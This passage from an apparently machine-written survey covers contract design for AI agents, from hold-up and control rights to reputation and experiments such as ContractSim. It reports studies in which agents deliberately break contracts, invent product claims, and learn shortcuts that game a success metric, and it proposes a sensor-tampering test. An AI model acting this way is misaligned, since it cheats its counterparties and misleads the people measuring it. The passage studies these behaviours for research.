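4. Name the interpreter. If it is a model, specify the version, the exact questions it will answer and the documents it may use. Run it on the test cases several times and in several wordings. If its answers change, rewrite the term or choose another interpreter. Let it answer "unclear", and name a person who will then decide.
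5. Require the worker to ask when two reasonable readings would lead to different work and the difference is large or irreversible. Give the buyer a time limit, and state which reading applies if it doesn't reply. Make the question and answer part of the contract.
6. Before signing, have each agent list what it will still need that the contract doesn't provide. This might have helped the agents in CT-Bench, which stopped trading even though their contracts covered too few squares.

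A duty to ask about ambiguous terms suits software agents because they can exchange a question and an answer in seconds. A worker breaches this duty if it silently chooses the reading that is cheaper to carry out, even if that reading is defensible. But a worker that is running late could ask trivial questions to gain time, so the deadline should move only if the buyer takes too long to reply.

The parties must also decide how consistent the interpreter has to be before its answer counts. In about half of the insurance disputes, GPT-4 reached the same decision under at least eight of the nine wordings. If a contract had required that much agreement, a person would have had to decide the other half. Leaving out confusing questions, such as those with double negatives, should reduce the number of disputes that go to a person without hiding real uncertainty.

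### Precision and adaptability

Precise terms make verdicts more predictable, but they can require the wrong thing in a situation that nobody foresaw. Wyse and colleagues acknowledge that their programmatic contracts may work less well in more volatile settings. CT-Bench did not test this, because the board never changed and the players could see all of it from the start. The game was also easier to describe than most real jobs, since a list of squares and colours could express almost every useful promise about moves.

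The records job shows how to compare the two costs. With a loose term that the judge misreads 18% of the time, the buyer spends an extra 0.56 per job on audits. Suppose a precise term eliminates the misreadings but makes the worker follow the newest source even when it is obviously corrupted, which reduces the value of the finished records by 8. The precise term is better if this happens in fewer than about 7% of jobs. If the judge misreads the loose term only 5% of the time, the extra audits cost 0.11 per job, and the precise term is better only if the problem affects fewer than about 1.4% of jobs. As models become better at interpreting contracts, parties can use loose terms more often.

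Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that parties sometimes leave a term open on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or want an adjudicator to decide later with better information. Agents can renegotiate quickly, but a worker that already holds the buyer's records could demand a high price when an open term has to be settled. A contract that leaves a term open should therefore limit how much the price can change.

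Amounts, deadlines, identities and irreversible actions usually need precise terms, while quality and unusual events often need looser ones with agreed examples. Even a precise term can include an exception. Quoine's rule that filled orders were irreversible gave traders certainty, but it didn't allow Quoine to cancel 13 trades made at 250 times the market rate. A rule that made trades final unless the price was more than double, or less than half, that of a named outside index would have allowed Quoine to cancel those trades while keeping nearly all of that certainty.

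## Securing performance that the parties can see but cannot prove

A buyer can know that a worker did a poor job and still be unable to prove it to an adjudicator. Better logs, audits and contract wording make proof easier, but it will often cost more than a small job is worth. The parties then need an arrangement that works without proof. They can decide in advance who controls the things they both depend on, use a procedure that makes each side reveal what it saw, or rely on the value of future business.

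### A tool that only one buyer can use

Suppose a worker agent can adapt a data-cleaning tool to one buyer's unusual database. The adaptation costs the worker 8 and raises the tool's value to the buyer from 10 to 22, a net gain of 4. The tool is worth nothing to anyone else. The buyer can see whether the worker adapted it, but neither side can prove it, so the contract can't set a higher price for an adapted tool.

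Once the worker has spent the 8, it can't recover the money. If the buyer then offers 1, the worker loses 7 by accepting and 8 by refusing, so it accepts. A worker that foresees this will not adapt the tool. This is the hold-up problem, and fairer bargaining may not solve it. If the two sides split the tool's value equally, the worker gets 11 for an adapted tool and 5 for an unadapted one, and the extra 6 doesn't cover the cost of 8.

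In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol a problem with these numbers under several contracts. They compared the results with those of Hoppe and Schmitz's (2011) experiment on people.

| Contract | Agents: sellers that invested | People: pairs in which the seller invested |
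|---|---|---|
| None, so the buyer names a price afterwards | 0% | 41.5% |
| Automatic sale at 15 | 0% | 23.4% |
| Buyer may buy at 15, otherwise no sale | 100% | 90.9% |
| Buyer may buy at 15 or offer another price | 0% | 67.2% |

The option to buy at 15 works because the buyer will pay that much for a tool worth 22 but not for one worth 10. The worker therefore earns 7 after costs by adapting the tool and nothing otherwise. Nobody has to prove that the tool was adapted, because the buyer's decision to purchase triggers the payment. The option price must be above both the worker's cost and the unadapted value, and below the adapted value.

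If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a lower offer, the option no longer protects the seller's investment. People often invested anyway, but the agents never did. When Yao and colleagues asked buyer agents what they would pay for a unit that the seller had already adapted, none offered more than $1,000 for one worth $22,000. In 48 games where the buyer would have bought even an unadapted unit, adapting only added cost and no seller did it, so the agents were not just following a rule that options protect investment.

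A second offer may be hard to rule out. A program can reject one, but after the option lapses both firms would gain by making a new deal outside the program. Destroying the tool would not help much either, since the worker could keep a copy. The parties also have to know roughly what the tool will be worth, which is unrealistic in a long relationship where nobody can predict which adaptations will be useful.

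### Giving someone control

Because a contract can't list every decision, Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which the contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover everything else and belong to the owner of the asset. If a publisher's contract with a printer doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether to do one. The two firms can still negotiate an efficient deal when the question comes up, but the owner will get a larger share of the gain. Because each side anticipates its share, ownership affects how much each invests beforehand.

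Suppose the worker could sell the adapted tool to one of the buyer's competitors for 6 if it had the right to reuse the buyer's sample data. If the two sides split the gain from dealing with each other equally, the worker now gets 6 + (22 − 6) ÷ 2 = 14 for an adapted tool, compared with 5 for an unadapted one. The extra 9 is more than the 8 it costs to adapt the tool, so the worker adapts it. The buyer keeps 8 instead of 5, so it is better off giving up control of the data.

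Moving control can also discourage investment by the party that loses it. Suppose the buyer could spend 3 on documenting its data, which would make either version of the tool worth 8 more to anyone with the right to use the data. If the buyer controls the data, the documentation raises the price by 4 and leaves the buyer with the other 4, which is more than the 3 it spent. If the worker controls the data, the worker's alternative also improves by 8, so the price rises by the full 8 and the buyer gains nothing from documenting. Giving the worker control would therefore secure an adaptation with a net value of 4 but lose documentation with a net value of 5.

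Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, define control more narrowly, as the right to exclude others from an asset. In their example, a chef on a yacht can spend 100 learning to cook dishes worth 240 to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree, and a three-way split gives the chef only 80. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper, and a two-way split gives the chef 120. The chef therefore learns the skill only if the skipper has no veto. Hart and Moore also find that assets that are useless apart should have one owner, because separate owners can each hold up everyone else. For software agents, a dataset and the only key that decrypts it are an example of such assets.

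### Control over data, credentials and replacement

For AI agents, the most important assets are usually information and access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the residual right over data as the right to decide on unforeseen uses, and finds a problem with each possible holder. A company that controls the data will tend to exploit new uses at the expense of the people it describes. If those people hold the right, they face constant requests for consent. An intermediary may pursue its own interests. In a contract between two firms, a sensible compromise is to let the worker reuse general methods it learned from the data but not the records.

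Credentials can give a third party a veto, like the skipper's. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, the firm that supplies the user's agent, and a platform where the user has an account. If the platform can block agents whenever it likes, the user and the supplier invest too little in making the agent work well there. If the user has an unconditional right to send an agent, the supplier invests too little in safety, because others bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu propose protecting access only for agents that meet verifiable standards, such as keeping audit records and respecting limits on request rates. Their simulations favour this arrangement, but they chose the numbers to illustrate the theory, so the results are not evidence about any real platform.

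The right to replace an agent is valuable mainly if the buyer can keep everything else. Hart and Moore point out that a firm's owner can dismiss one worker, while its customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Likewise, a buyer that hosts an agent and owns its memory and tools can replace the underlying model without losing them, while a buyer that rents the whole service would have to start again. But a supplier that expects to be replaced has less reason to improve the agent's memory, so the buyer may need to pay for that separately.

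The right to overrule an agent can also discourage it from gathering information. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model in which an agent has less reason to do so if its principal has both the authority and the knowledge to make the final decision. The right to stop an agent that is about to cause serious harm is worth keeping despite this effect, but the effect is a reason for the buyer to pay for completed work when it stops the agent for any other purpose.

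### Making the parties reveal what they saw

The case for control rights rests on the assumption that a contract can't depend on facts that both parties know but can't prove. Moore and Repullo (1988) and Maskin and Tirole (1999) challenged that assumption. An adjudicator may be unable to judge a tool's quality, but it can record what each party says about it, and the contract can make lying unprofitable. If such message mechanisms work, they remove much of the need to protect investment through control.

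*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) describes a simple mechanism. Suppose a tool is worth 14 to the buyer if its quality is high and 10 if it is low, and the parties want the price to equal the true value.

1. The buyer reports "high" or "low". If it reports "high", it pays 14 and the procedure ends.
2. If the buyer reports "low" and the seller doesn't challenge the report, the buyer pays 10.
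3. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the tool for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts this test offer, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays the third party 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the tool.

If the buyer reports a high-quality tool as "low" and the seller challenges, the buyer has already lost the 9 when it decides on the test offer. It accepts, because the offer brings it 14 − 6 = 8 and a coin toss for the tool is worth only 7. The seller challenges because that brings it 15 instead of the 10 it would get by staying silent. The buyer ends up with 8 − 9 = −1, compared with 0 if it had told the truth.

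If the tool is low quality, the buyer refuses the test offer because accepting would bring it 10 − 6 = 4, while the coin toss is worth 5. The seller doesn't challenge an honest report because doing so would leave it with 5 − 9 = −4 instead of 10. In equilibrium, the buyer tells the truth and nobody pays a fine. In the earlier tool example, a mechanism that made the price equal the true value would pay the worker 12 more for adapting the tool, which is more than the worker's cost of 8.

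### How a small doubt breaks the mechanism

This reasoning requires each side to know what the tool is worth, to know that the other side knows, and so on. Aghion and colleagues show that even slight doubt can make truthful reporting fail. Suppose high and low quality are equally likely, the seller misjudges quality 1% of the time, and the buyer misjudges it only 0.01% of the time. If the buyer always reported honestly, a seller that saw high quality but heard "low" would think it 99% likely that its own judgment was wrong, so it would not risk a challenge. The buyer could then save 4 by reporting "low" for a high-quality tool, so honest reporting can't be an equilibrium.

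Reducing the doubt doesn't help as long as the buyer still has much better information than the seller. With a slightly different pattern of errors, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer always reports "low" and the seller never challenges.

Aghion and colleagues prove that a bad equilibrium of this kind can arise in any such multi-stage mechanism, unless the rule it enforces is "Maskin monotonic". Roughly, a rule is monotonic if it keeps an outcome whenever no party comes to like that outcome less relative to the alternatives. A price that tracks quality breaks this condition. When quality rises from low to high, the buyer likes getting the tool for 10 more and the seller likes it just as much, yet the price is supposed to change. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, calls this the main negative result of its period on implementing rules through mechanisms.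 The theorem shows that some very small doubts are harmful, but not that all are.

Laboratory experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. Aghion, Fehr and colleagues (2016), in *The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation*, found that buyers lied about high-quality goods more than 30% of the time even when both sides knew the quality for certain. Sellers challenged over 90% of lies and fewer than 5% of honest reports, so lying was usually a mistake. Many buyers lied because they feared the seller would challenge an honest report. When the information was only 90% or 95% accurate, lying rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. Lying was about as common at 99% accuracy as at 95%.

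Fines can also provoke retaliation. *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2014) describes an experiment in which buyers often slightly understated a good's value. When sellers challenged them, the buyers rejected about 80% of the test offers, although accepting would have earned them more. Most pairs opted out of the mechanism when they could. Smaller fines didn't solve the problem, because buyers then told the truth only 34.5% of the time.

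Newer designs have done better. *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (Fehr, Powell and Wilkening, 2021) reports high rates of truth-telling for a version that took retaliation into account. *Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-stage mechanism based on simultaneous reports. In theory it withstands small doubts. In the laboratory people chose to use it, and it produced mostly honest reports and efficient investment. The evidence is therefore much stronger against the original mechanism than against message mechanisms in general.

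### Whether AI agents would do better

All of these experiments used people, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference. The AI agents that Yao and colleagues tested would probably retaliate less. The AI sellers accepted prices close to zero when refusing would have left them with nothing, whereas the human buyers in the fines experiment paid to punish the other side. The agents also predicted each other well. Buyers put the chance of investment at 99% when the option ruled out a second offer, and at 5% or less under the other contracts. An agent that expects its counterpart to reason this way has little cause to fear that an honest report will be challenged.

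That confidence would be misplaced with a weaker counterpart. In a game where the buyer invested and could name the price, GPT-5.6 Luna gave up an average of 88.9 out of a possible 137.0, mostly by offering far more than necessary, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up 31.8. An agent that doesn't know which model it faces may reasonably doubt that a liar would accept the test offer.

AI agents probably have no advantage in knowing what the other side saw. Two agents may judge the same work with different models, tools and files, and their judgements will probably agree less than 99% of the time. Letting both read one shared record would remove much of the doubt, but an adjudicator could usually read it too, so the parties would not need the mechanism. AI agents seem to reduce irrational behaviour more than uncertainty about the facts, so mechanisms that still work when the parties have small doubts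 are better to try with them.

### Relying on future jobs

A relational contract uses the threat of losing future business. Suppose the buyer in the records job pays 10 in advance, sees afterwards how careful the work was, and never hires a careless worker again. The worker earns 4 from each careful job and 9 from a single careless one. Let δ be the discount factor, the value to the worker today of 1 it would earn from the next job. It takes account of both impatience and the chance that there won't be a next job. Careful work is worthwhile if

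4 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 9, which means δ ≥ 5/9

If only the chance of another job matters, the worker must expect at least 2.25 jobs in total, including the current one.

The worker also has to earn enough profit to care about losing it. At a price of *p*, the threshold for δ becomes 5 ÷ (*p* − 1). If competition pushed the price down from 10 to 7, δ would have to be at least 5/6, and at 6 the worker would have no profit to lose. A buyer that always takes the cheapest offer may therefore remove the worker's reason to be careful. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) uses the same logic in a model where AI agents check their answers to avoid losing future profits.

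The buyer can do better by paying in two parts, such as 7 in advance and a promised 3 after seeing careful work. A careless worker now keeps only 6, but the buyer may be tempted to withhold the 3. If the relationship ends when either side breaks its promise, both will keep their promises as long as δ is at least 1/3. Levin (2003) proved a general version of this result. Because money can move the gains between the parties, their ability to sustain careful work depends on whether their combined future gain outweighs their combined temptation to cheat. Here the combined gain is 10 per job and the combined temptation is 5.

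Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2002) linked relational contracts to control, because ownership affects what a party can gain by breaking its promise. Suppose the buyer pays the full 10 in advance, and a worker that is leaving anyway can sell the buyer's data for 6. The worker would gain 15 by being careless and selling the data, so the threshold would rise from 5/9 to 11/15. The data rights that protect a worker from hold-up can therefore make a relational contract harder to sustain.

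Agents may not rely on such promises as readily as people do. Yao and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kirshner and others in which language models chose enforceable contracts where people often chose bonuses based on trust. Hadfield and Koh write that relational contracts usually depend on money, while many agents learn to pursue narrow targets such as the number of customers served. The promise of a later bonus will influence such an agent only if its owner builds the bonus into its goals.

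### Identities, short lives and erasable records

The threshold of 5/9 assumes that a careless worker loses all its future business. But a worker can escape that loss, or an unpaid fine, by taking a new name. If starting again costs less than the 5 it saves by being careless, it will be careless no matter how patient it is. An honest newcomer would pay a non-refundable entry fee of 5 only once, and the fee is slightly more than its profit from one job, while a cheat would have to pay it after every job.

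Replacing agents often has a similar effect. If there is a 50% chance after each job that the owner will replace the agent and nobody will hold the new one responsible for the old one's work, δ is at most 0.5. That is too low to keep the worker careful if the buyer pays everything in advance, but high enough if it pays 7 in advance and 3 afterwards. A known end date is worse, because the worker has no reason to be careful on the last job and the buyer won't pay 10 for it. The worker then has nothing to lose by being careless on the job before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier job. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that designers can influence an agent's discount factor through the continuity of its identity. The simplest way is to attach the record to the firm, so that deleting an agent doesn't delete the firm's history.

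Records matter even more when a worker serves many buyers who each hire it once. Hadfield and Koh explain that such buyers can still sustain cooperation if each can see how the worker treated the others. If δ is 0.7, the worker will be careful only if it has at least a 54% chance of losing its future business after a careless job. A worker that can erase half of its bad reviews would therefore be careless.

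Hadfield and Koh report a result by Pei (2025) that when players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players but can sometimes survive among "medium-lived" ones. They also note that if records are kept forever, customers may crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories, and one accidental violation could exclude an agent permanently. Letting old violations expire would give agents a second chance, but the buyer, or a record keeper independent of the worker, should control when they expire.

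A good score also means little without enough history. Gatta and colleagues separate a reputation's level from its maturity, meaning the amount of evidence supporting it. ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard, provides public registries for agents' identities, reputations and validations. Anyone can read the history, but a public address doesn't necessarily identify the firm behind it, and one owner can run several agents that praise one another. Buyers should give more weight to reviews tied to real payments from independent firms.

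### Choosing an arrangement

| Situation | What to try first | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| One delivery, with values that both sides can estimate | An option to buy at a fixed price | Whether the buyer could make a cheaper deal after the option lapses |
| A long project with investments that nobody can list in advance | Control rights | Whose investment matters most, and who could block the work |
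| Frequent jobs whose quality the buyer soon sees | Repeated dealing, with part of the price paid afterwards | The chance of another job, the worker's profit and the cost of a new identity |
| One valuable deal in which both sides clearly saw the same fact | A message mechanism | How the actual agents report when they disagree slightly |

For small jobs, repeated dealing is usually the best arrangement to try first, because it needs no adjudicator and little drafting. It works less well when the buyer sees only a noisy sign of quality, because the buyer must then sometimes suspend a worker that did nothing wrong. It also fails when one large job is worth more to the worker than many later ones. In that case, the buyer should divide the job into stages or ask for a bond that depends on something verifiable.

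Control rights suit larger relationships. The parties should assign control of each asset separately. A buyer might keep its data and the right to stop the agent, while the worker keeps its general tools and a guaranteed period of access to the buyer's system. Guaranteed access keeps the buyer from threatening to shut the worker out as soon as the worker has adapted its tools.

A message mechanism is the hardest of these arrangements to get right, because a dispute can leave both sides paying fines. It makes sense only when the deal is large enough to justify trials with the same models. The fines should be no larger than the bonds and should go to someone who can't influence the reports. The parties should also prefer a design that has held up under small doubts. Their trials should include a few deliberately wrong observations, since people lied more under the original mechanism even when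 their information was 99% accurate.

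## Testing whether agents comply when compliance is only partly visible

A designer cannot learn from theory alone whether AI agents will keep a contract when part of the evidence is hidden. ContractSim, the test suite in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, comes closer than most experiments to testing this. Unlike CT-Bench, it doesn't enforce the contracts, so the agents can break them.

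### A caterer whose kitchen the customer can't see

In ContractSim's main setting, a customer with $200 hires a caterer to supply pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks. The customer pays in odd-numbered weeks, and the caterer buys ingredients and delivers in even-numbered weeks. Both see every payment and delivery, but only the caterer sees its stock, the ingredient prices, what has spoiled and how much of each ingredient order arrived. In the most uncertain environments, as little as half of an ingredient order may arrive, and up to two leftover units of each ingredient spoil between deliveries.

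The agents first negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. A separate model then translates their contract into constraints that set the price of each dish, the quantity of each delivery and the amount of each payment. It also records any clause that lets the caterer substitute dishes or make up a shortfall later, lets the customer deduct a shortfall from the next payment, or lets one side stop after the other breaches the contract. It leaves unclear terms blank. The researchers checked all the final contracts by hand and found no translation errors.

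With the constraints in this form, a program can work out how a rational party would act. Three such parties serve as baselines. A "complier" earns as much as it can while keeping the contract with at least 95% probability, where possible. An "exploiter" pays or delivers nothing. A "conditional complier" keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and then stops.

Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiated with each other and with copies of themselves, and reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations. About 85% of the contracts left both sides at least as well off as they would have been without a deal. But in one of the two most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings agreed on contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents left out clauses for handling shortfalls unless the researchers prompted them to include some.

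### How often the agents broke their contracts

The researchers tested performance separately, using 180 contracts they generated themselves. Each model played both roles against all three baselines. The total was 4,860 games, including those between the baselines. The table shows how often each model was the first to break the contract when its partner was a conditional complier, and how many of those breaches were deliberate.

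| Model | Customer broke contract | Deliberate | Caterer broke contract | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |
| Average | 54% | 93.6% | 29% | 55.6% |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once the caterer had delivered everything and could no longer retaliate. As a customer, it finished with an average of $366 in money and food, compared with $344 for the conditional complier. Raising a compliant caterer's chance of success from 55% to 95% made the contracts easier to keep, but the models still broke them about as often.

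Violation rates fell sharply, to between 2.8% and 13.1%, when the researchers prompted agents not to break the contract first, or told them that a violation could lose them future business. With both instructions, the customers' gains fell towards the baseline and the caterers' profits fell well below it. The future business existed only in the prompt, so this doesn't show how agents behave when they could actually lose it.

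The rates also depended on the scenario's story. The researchers turned one catering environment into an AI hosting contract by changing the names and multiplying all prices by 1,000. Averaged over both roles and all three partners, Opus 5's rate of breaking the contract first rose from 32% to 57%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 58% to 70%. The tendency to break contracts seems fairly robust, but the exact percentages are a poor guide to the rates in other jobs.

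### What the customer could infer from a missed delivery

Claude Opus 5.5 classified the breaches by reading each agent's reasoning from the week it broke the contract, along with its orders, deliveries and payments. This analysis is preliminary because the model labelled each breach only once and the researchers excluded 72 of the 447 breaches, which had no usable reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol committed 63 of the excluded breaches as a customer. If none of the 63 was deliberate, the share of its breaches as a customer that were deliberate would be 58% instead of 95%.

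A customer in the game can see that pizzas are missing, but not whether the caterer failed to order mozzarella or ordered it and received too little. If the customer knows only that its caterer is one of these three models, it can estimate that about 65% of breaches are deliberate. If it knows which model it hired, that estimate rises to 89% for Opus 5 or falls to 28% for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

The timing of a shortfall can also help distinguish a deliberate one from bad luck. In one of the contracts, the caterer owes two of each dish in each of five deliveries, and the customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6. After the fourth payment, in week 7, the caterer still has two deliveries to make but only $7 to collect. The ingredients would cost at least $32, unless the caterer has some left over, so a selfish caterer would stop delivering. This contract lets the caterer carry over a shortfall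 of up to two of each dish, so an empty delivery in week 8 would not yet be a breach. The breach would come in week 10, when the customer could withhold only the final $6. In week 2, by contrast, $118 is still to come, so a shortfall then is more likely to be bad luck.

The missing dishes are another clue. Soup needs only tomatoes, pasta needs mozzarella and basil, and pizza needs all three, so a caterer that has run out of tomatoes can still make pasta. Even in the most uncertain environments, at least half of an order arrives (rounded down), so a caterer that delivers nothing probably ordered very little or ran out of money. The customer can't calculate the odds, though, because only the caterer knows how often orders fall short.

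Even a genuine shortage may not be a good excuse. A caterer that needs four tomatoes could guarantee them by ordering eight, at twice the cost. If it ordered four and received two, an adjudicator would need the order records to decide whether the caterer should have ordered more.

The caterers in these games may also have been unusually lucky. In the four uncertain environments, the researchers designed the contracts so that a caterer doing its best would keep them only about 50% to 90% of the time, before accounting for any clauses that excused shortfalls. Yet the baseline caterer broke only 5 of the 180 contracts. The clauses explain part of this, but the main games also used the same random seed, the number that determines a simulator's chance events. With worse luck, more shortfalls would be innocent, so each one would be weaker evidence of bad faith.

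ContractSim therefore hides the cause of a breach but not the breach itself. The researchers score compliance using the simulator's complete record, but both agents can see the payments and deliveries that determine the score. No adjudicator has to reach a verdict, and the paper leaves arbitration and renegotiation to future work. The results are good evidence that agents will break promises when doing so benefits them, but the results don't show what happens when a breach is hard to detect.

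### Other experiments that hide part of the truth

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace that cannot directly observe breaches. AI merchants write product listings and can invent features to win sales. The simulator records which claims are false, but the marketplace receives only customer complaints, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake. The marketplace lowers a merchant's rating only when complaints exceed the level expected from such mistakes. Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule but only 91% under a penalty that counted every complaint.

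The penalty alone hardly changed how much the merchants lied. They lied much less only when, after their rating fell, they also received a note telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. With a persistent version of the note, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A penalty large enough in theory may therefore fail because the agent doesn't connect it with its own conduct. The four models are older, such as GPT-4.1 mini, and current agents may make the connection without help. The researchers calculated the effect of noisier complaints but did not test it with agents.

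*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests agents whose effort is hidden. Each agent can earn a small reward for itself or pay to look for a danger that threatens another agent, and then post a warning. GPT-5.6 Sol looked 99% of the time when looking cost 0.15, and 4% of the time when it cost 0.40. Malenfant then used an automatic method to improve the instructions for another model, Muse Spark 1.1. Its teams' success rate rose from 22% to 100%, but the agents almost stopped looking. They had learned to avoid the option that appeared most valuable, because it was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern, and to zero when Malenfant reversed it. Someone who measured only success would have wrongly concluded that the agents were looking for dangers.

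Some experiments vary the other parts of the problem. Bańka and Chudziak use error-free audits and subtract their cost from the agents' joint welfare, which fell from 1.64 with no audits to 1.54 when the risk manager audited every proposal. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), agents can't see how others behaved and rely on a public log of gossip. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) separates what agents do from what the public record reports, and varies how many agents are corrupted. But in that game, the group succeeds when enough of the publicly reported actions are cooperative. A test of compliance should base the benefits of the work on what agents actually did, because falsely reporting work doesn't produce its benefits.

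### A procedure for a better experiment

1. **Keep separate records.** Record what really happened, what each party saw and what the adjudicator saw. Payments should depend only on the adjudicator's record. Use the true record only to run the world and to score the results.
2. **Vary the two kinds of error separately.** Change how often the evidence misses a breach while holding false alarms constant, then do the reverse. Include one realistic level, such as VeriCUA's 68% catch rate and 2.5% false accusation rate on desktop tasks. Use many random seeds.
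3. **Vary the price and accuracy of audits.** *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) shows that a fixed checking cost doesn't change the best share to pay the agent, but it can make the contract not worth signing. The experiment should include audits expensive enough for this to happen.
4. **Let agents choose what to disclose.** In some games they should be able to withhold records but not forge them, and in others they should be able to do both. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (2026) makes a similar distinction. An agent whose costs the principal can verify must carry out the action as disclosed, while one with unverifiable costs can claim any cost and then do the work as cheaply as possible.
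5. **Look for shortcuts.** Change any pattern that could let agents succeed without doing the promised work, and see whether they still succeed.
6. **Report missed breaches, false accusations and welfare after audit costs.** Give separate error rates for deliberate breaches and bad luck, and say who bears the losses.
7. **Check the scoring by hand.** Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, found that errors in their own scoring had exaggerated the advantage of structured negotiation. After correction, unstructured negotiation succeeded about 97% of the time with one of the two models, compared with 100% for the structured version.

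### A proposed test: Cleanup with a sensor that miscounts

This proposed design could test the finding that contracts raise total reward in Cleanup, the game in which apples grow only if agents clear waste from a river. Its numbers are predictions rather than results. Suppose clearing a piece of waste takes one step, in which the agent could have picked apples worth 1, and gives the group extra apples worth 3. The contract pays an agent 1.5 for each piece that a sensor records, and the other agents fund that payment equally.

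At each step, the sensor records a clearing with probability *d* if the agent cleared waste and with probability *f* if it did not. As with the fines in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the extra pay for clearing, 1.5(*d* − *f*), has to exceed 1.

| Real clearings recorded (*d*) | False clearings recorded (*f*) | Extra pay for clearing | Do agents clear at 1.5? | Payment must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
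| 100% | 0% | 1.50 | Yes | 1.00 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.20 | Yes | 1.25 |
| 75% | 15% | 0.90 | No | 1.67 |
| 60% | 30% | 0.45 | No | 3.33 |
| 40% | 40% | 0 | No | No payment works |

The experiment would run each sensor under these conditions:

- **No contract.** This is the baseline.
- **Fixed contract.** The payment stays at 1.5, the amount chosen for a perfect sensor. Cleaning should collapse between the second and third rows.
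- **New contract.** The agents learn about the sensor and choose the payment again. Cleaning should return in the third and fourth rows.
- **Capped contract.** No payment can exceed 2 per piece. Cleaning should return in the third row but not in the fourth.
- **Tampering.** Agents can tip waste into the river and clear it again. This takes two steps, so it should happen only when the extra pay for clearing exceeds 2. A designer who expected the 60% sensor and paid 3.34 would cause this problem if the sensor was really the 90% one, because the extra pay would be about 2.67.

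A further test would use a sensor that counts correctly but credits the wrong agent 25% of the time. An agent whose work is credited to another loses its payment and must help pay the other agent. At a payment of 1.5, the extra pay for clearing would average 0.75 with two agents, 1.00 with four and 1.07 with eight. Misplaced credit should therefore discourage clearing more in small groups, provided that clearing costs each agent the same whatever the group's size.

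Measuring missed breaches and false accusations also requires a definite promise in the contract. Suppose each agent promises to clear 20 pieces in 100 steps, and the adjudicator suspects a breach when the sensor records fewer than 21. With the 75% sensor, a compliant agent averages 27 recorded pieces and an idle one averages 15. The adjudicator would wrongly suspect about 4% of compliant agents and miss about 7% of idle ones. It would also miss more than half of the agents that cleared only 10 pieces, so the experiment should include partial breaches.

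An audit could then establish the true count. Keeping the promise gains the group 20 × (3 − 1) = 40 per agent. If an audit costs 10, auditing everyone would use up a quarter of that gain, but auditing only suspects would cost about 0.4 per agent when everyone complies. If an audit costs 50, auditing everyone would be worse than having no contract. Suspects could also submit their own logs. If they can't forge entries, compliant agents should submit their logs, and not submitting them should count as evidence against the others. If forging is free, the logs should make no difference.

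The researchers would first have to measure how much reward an agent gives up by clearing in the actual game, because this amount changes as apples grow and disappear. They should also train the agents until their behaviour settles, since stopping too early could make a workable contract look like a failure. Molina Concha and colleagues found in their own version of Cleanup that contracts with a high tax on harvested apples took longer to reach stable performance, and a noisy sensor might slow learning too.

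The main result would be the share of the original gain that survives:

(*W*(sensor) − *W*(no contract)) ÷ (*W*(perfect sensor) − *W*(no contract))

Here *W* is the total reward after audit costs. The full-observation finding would be robust if at least 80% of the gain remained with the 75% sensor, a payment cap and the chance to tamper. The researchers should fix that threshold in advance and require the whole 95% confidence interval, calculated over many training runs, to lie above it. If the gain remained only without the cap, the finding would depend on agents' ability to make large payments. If the recorded clearings rose but the apple harvest did not, the agents would have learned to make the sensor record clearings without cleaning the river.
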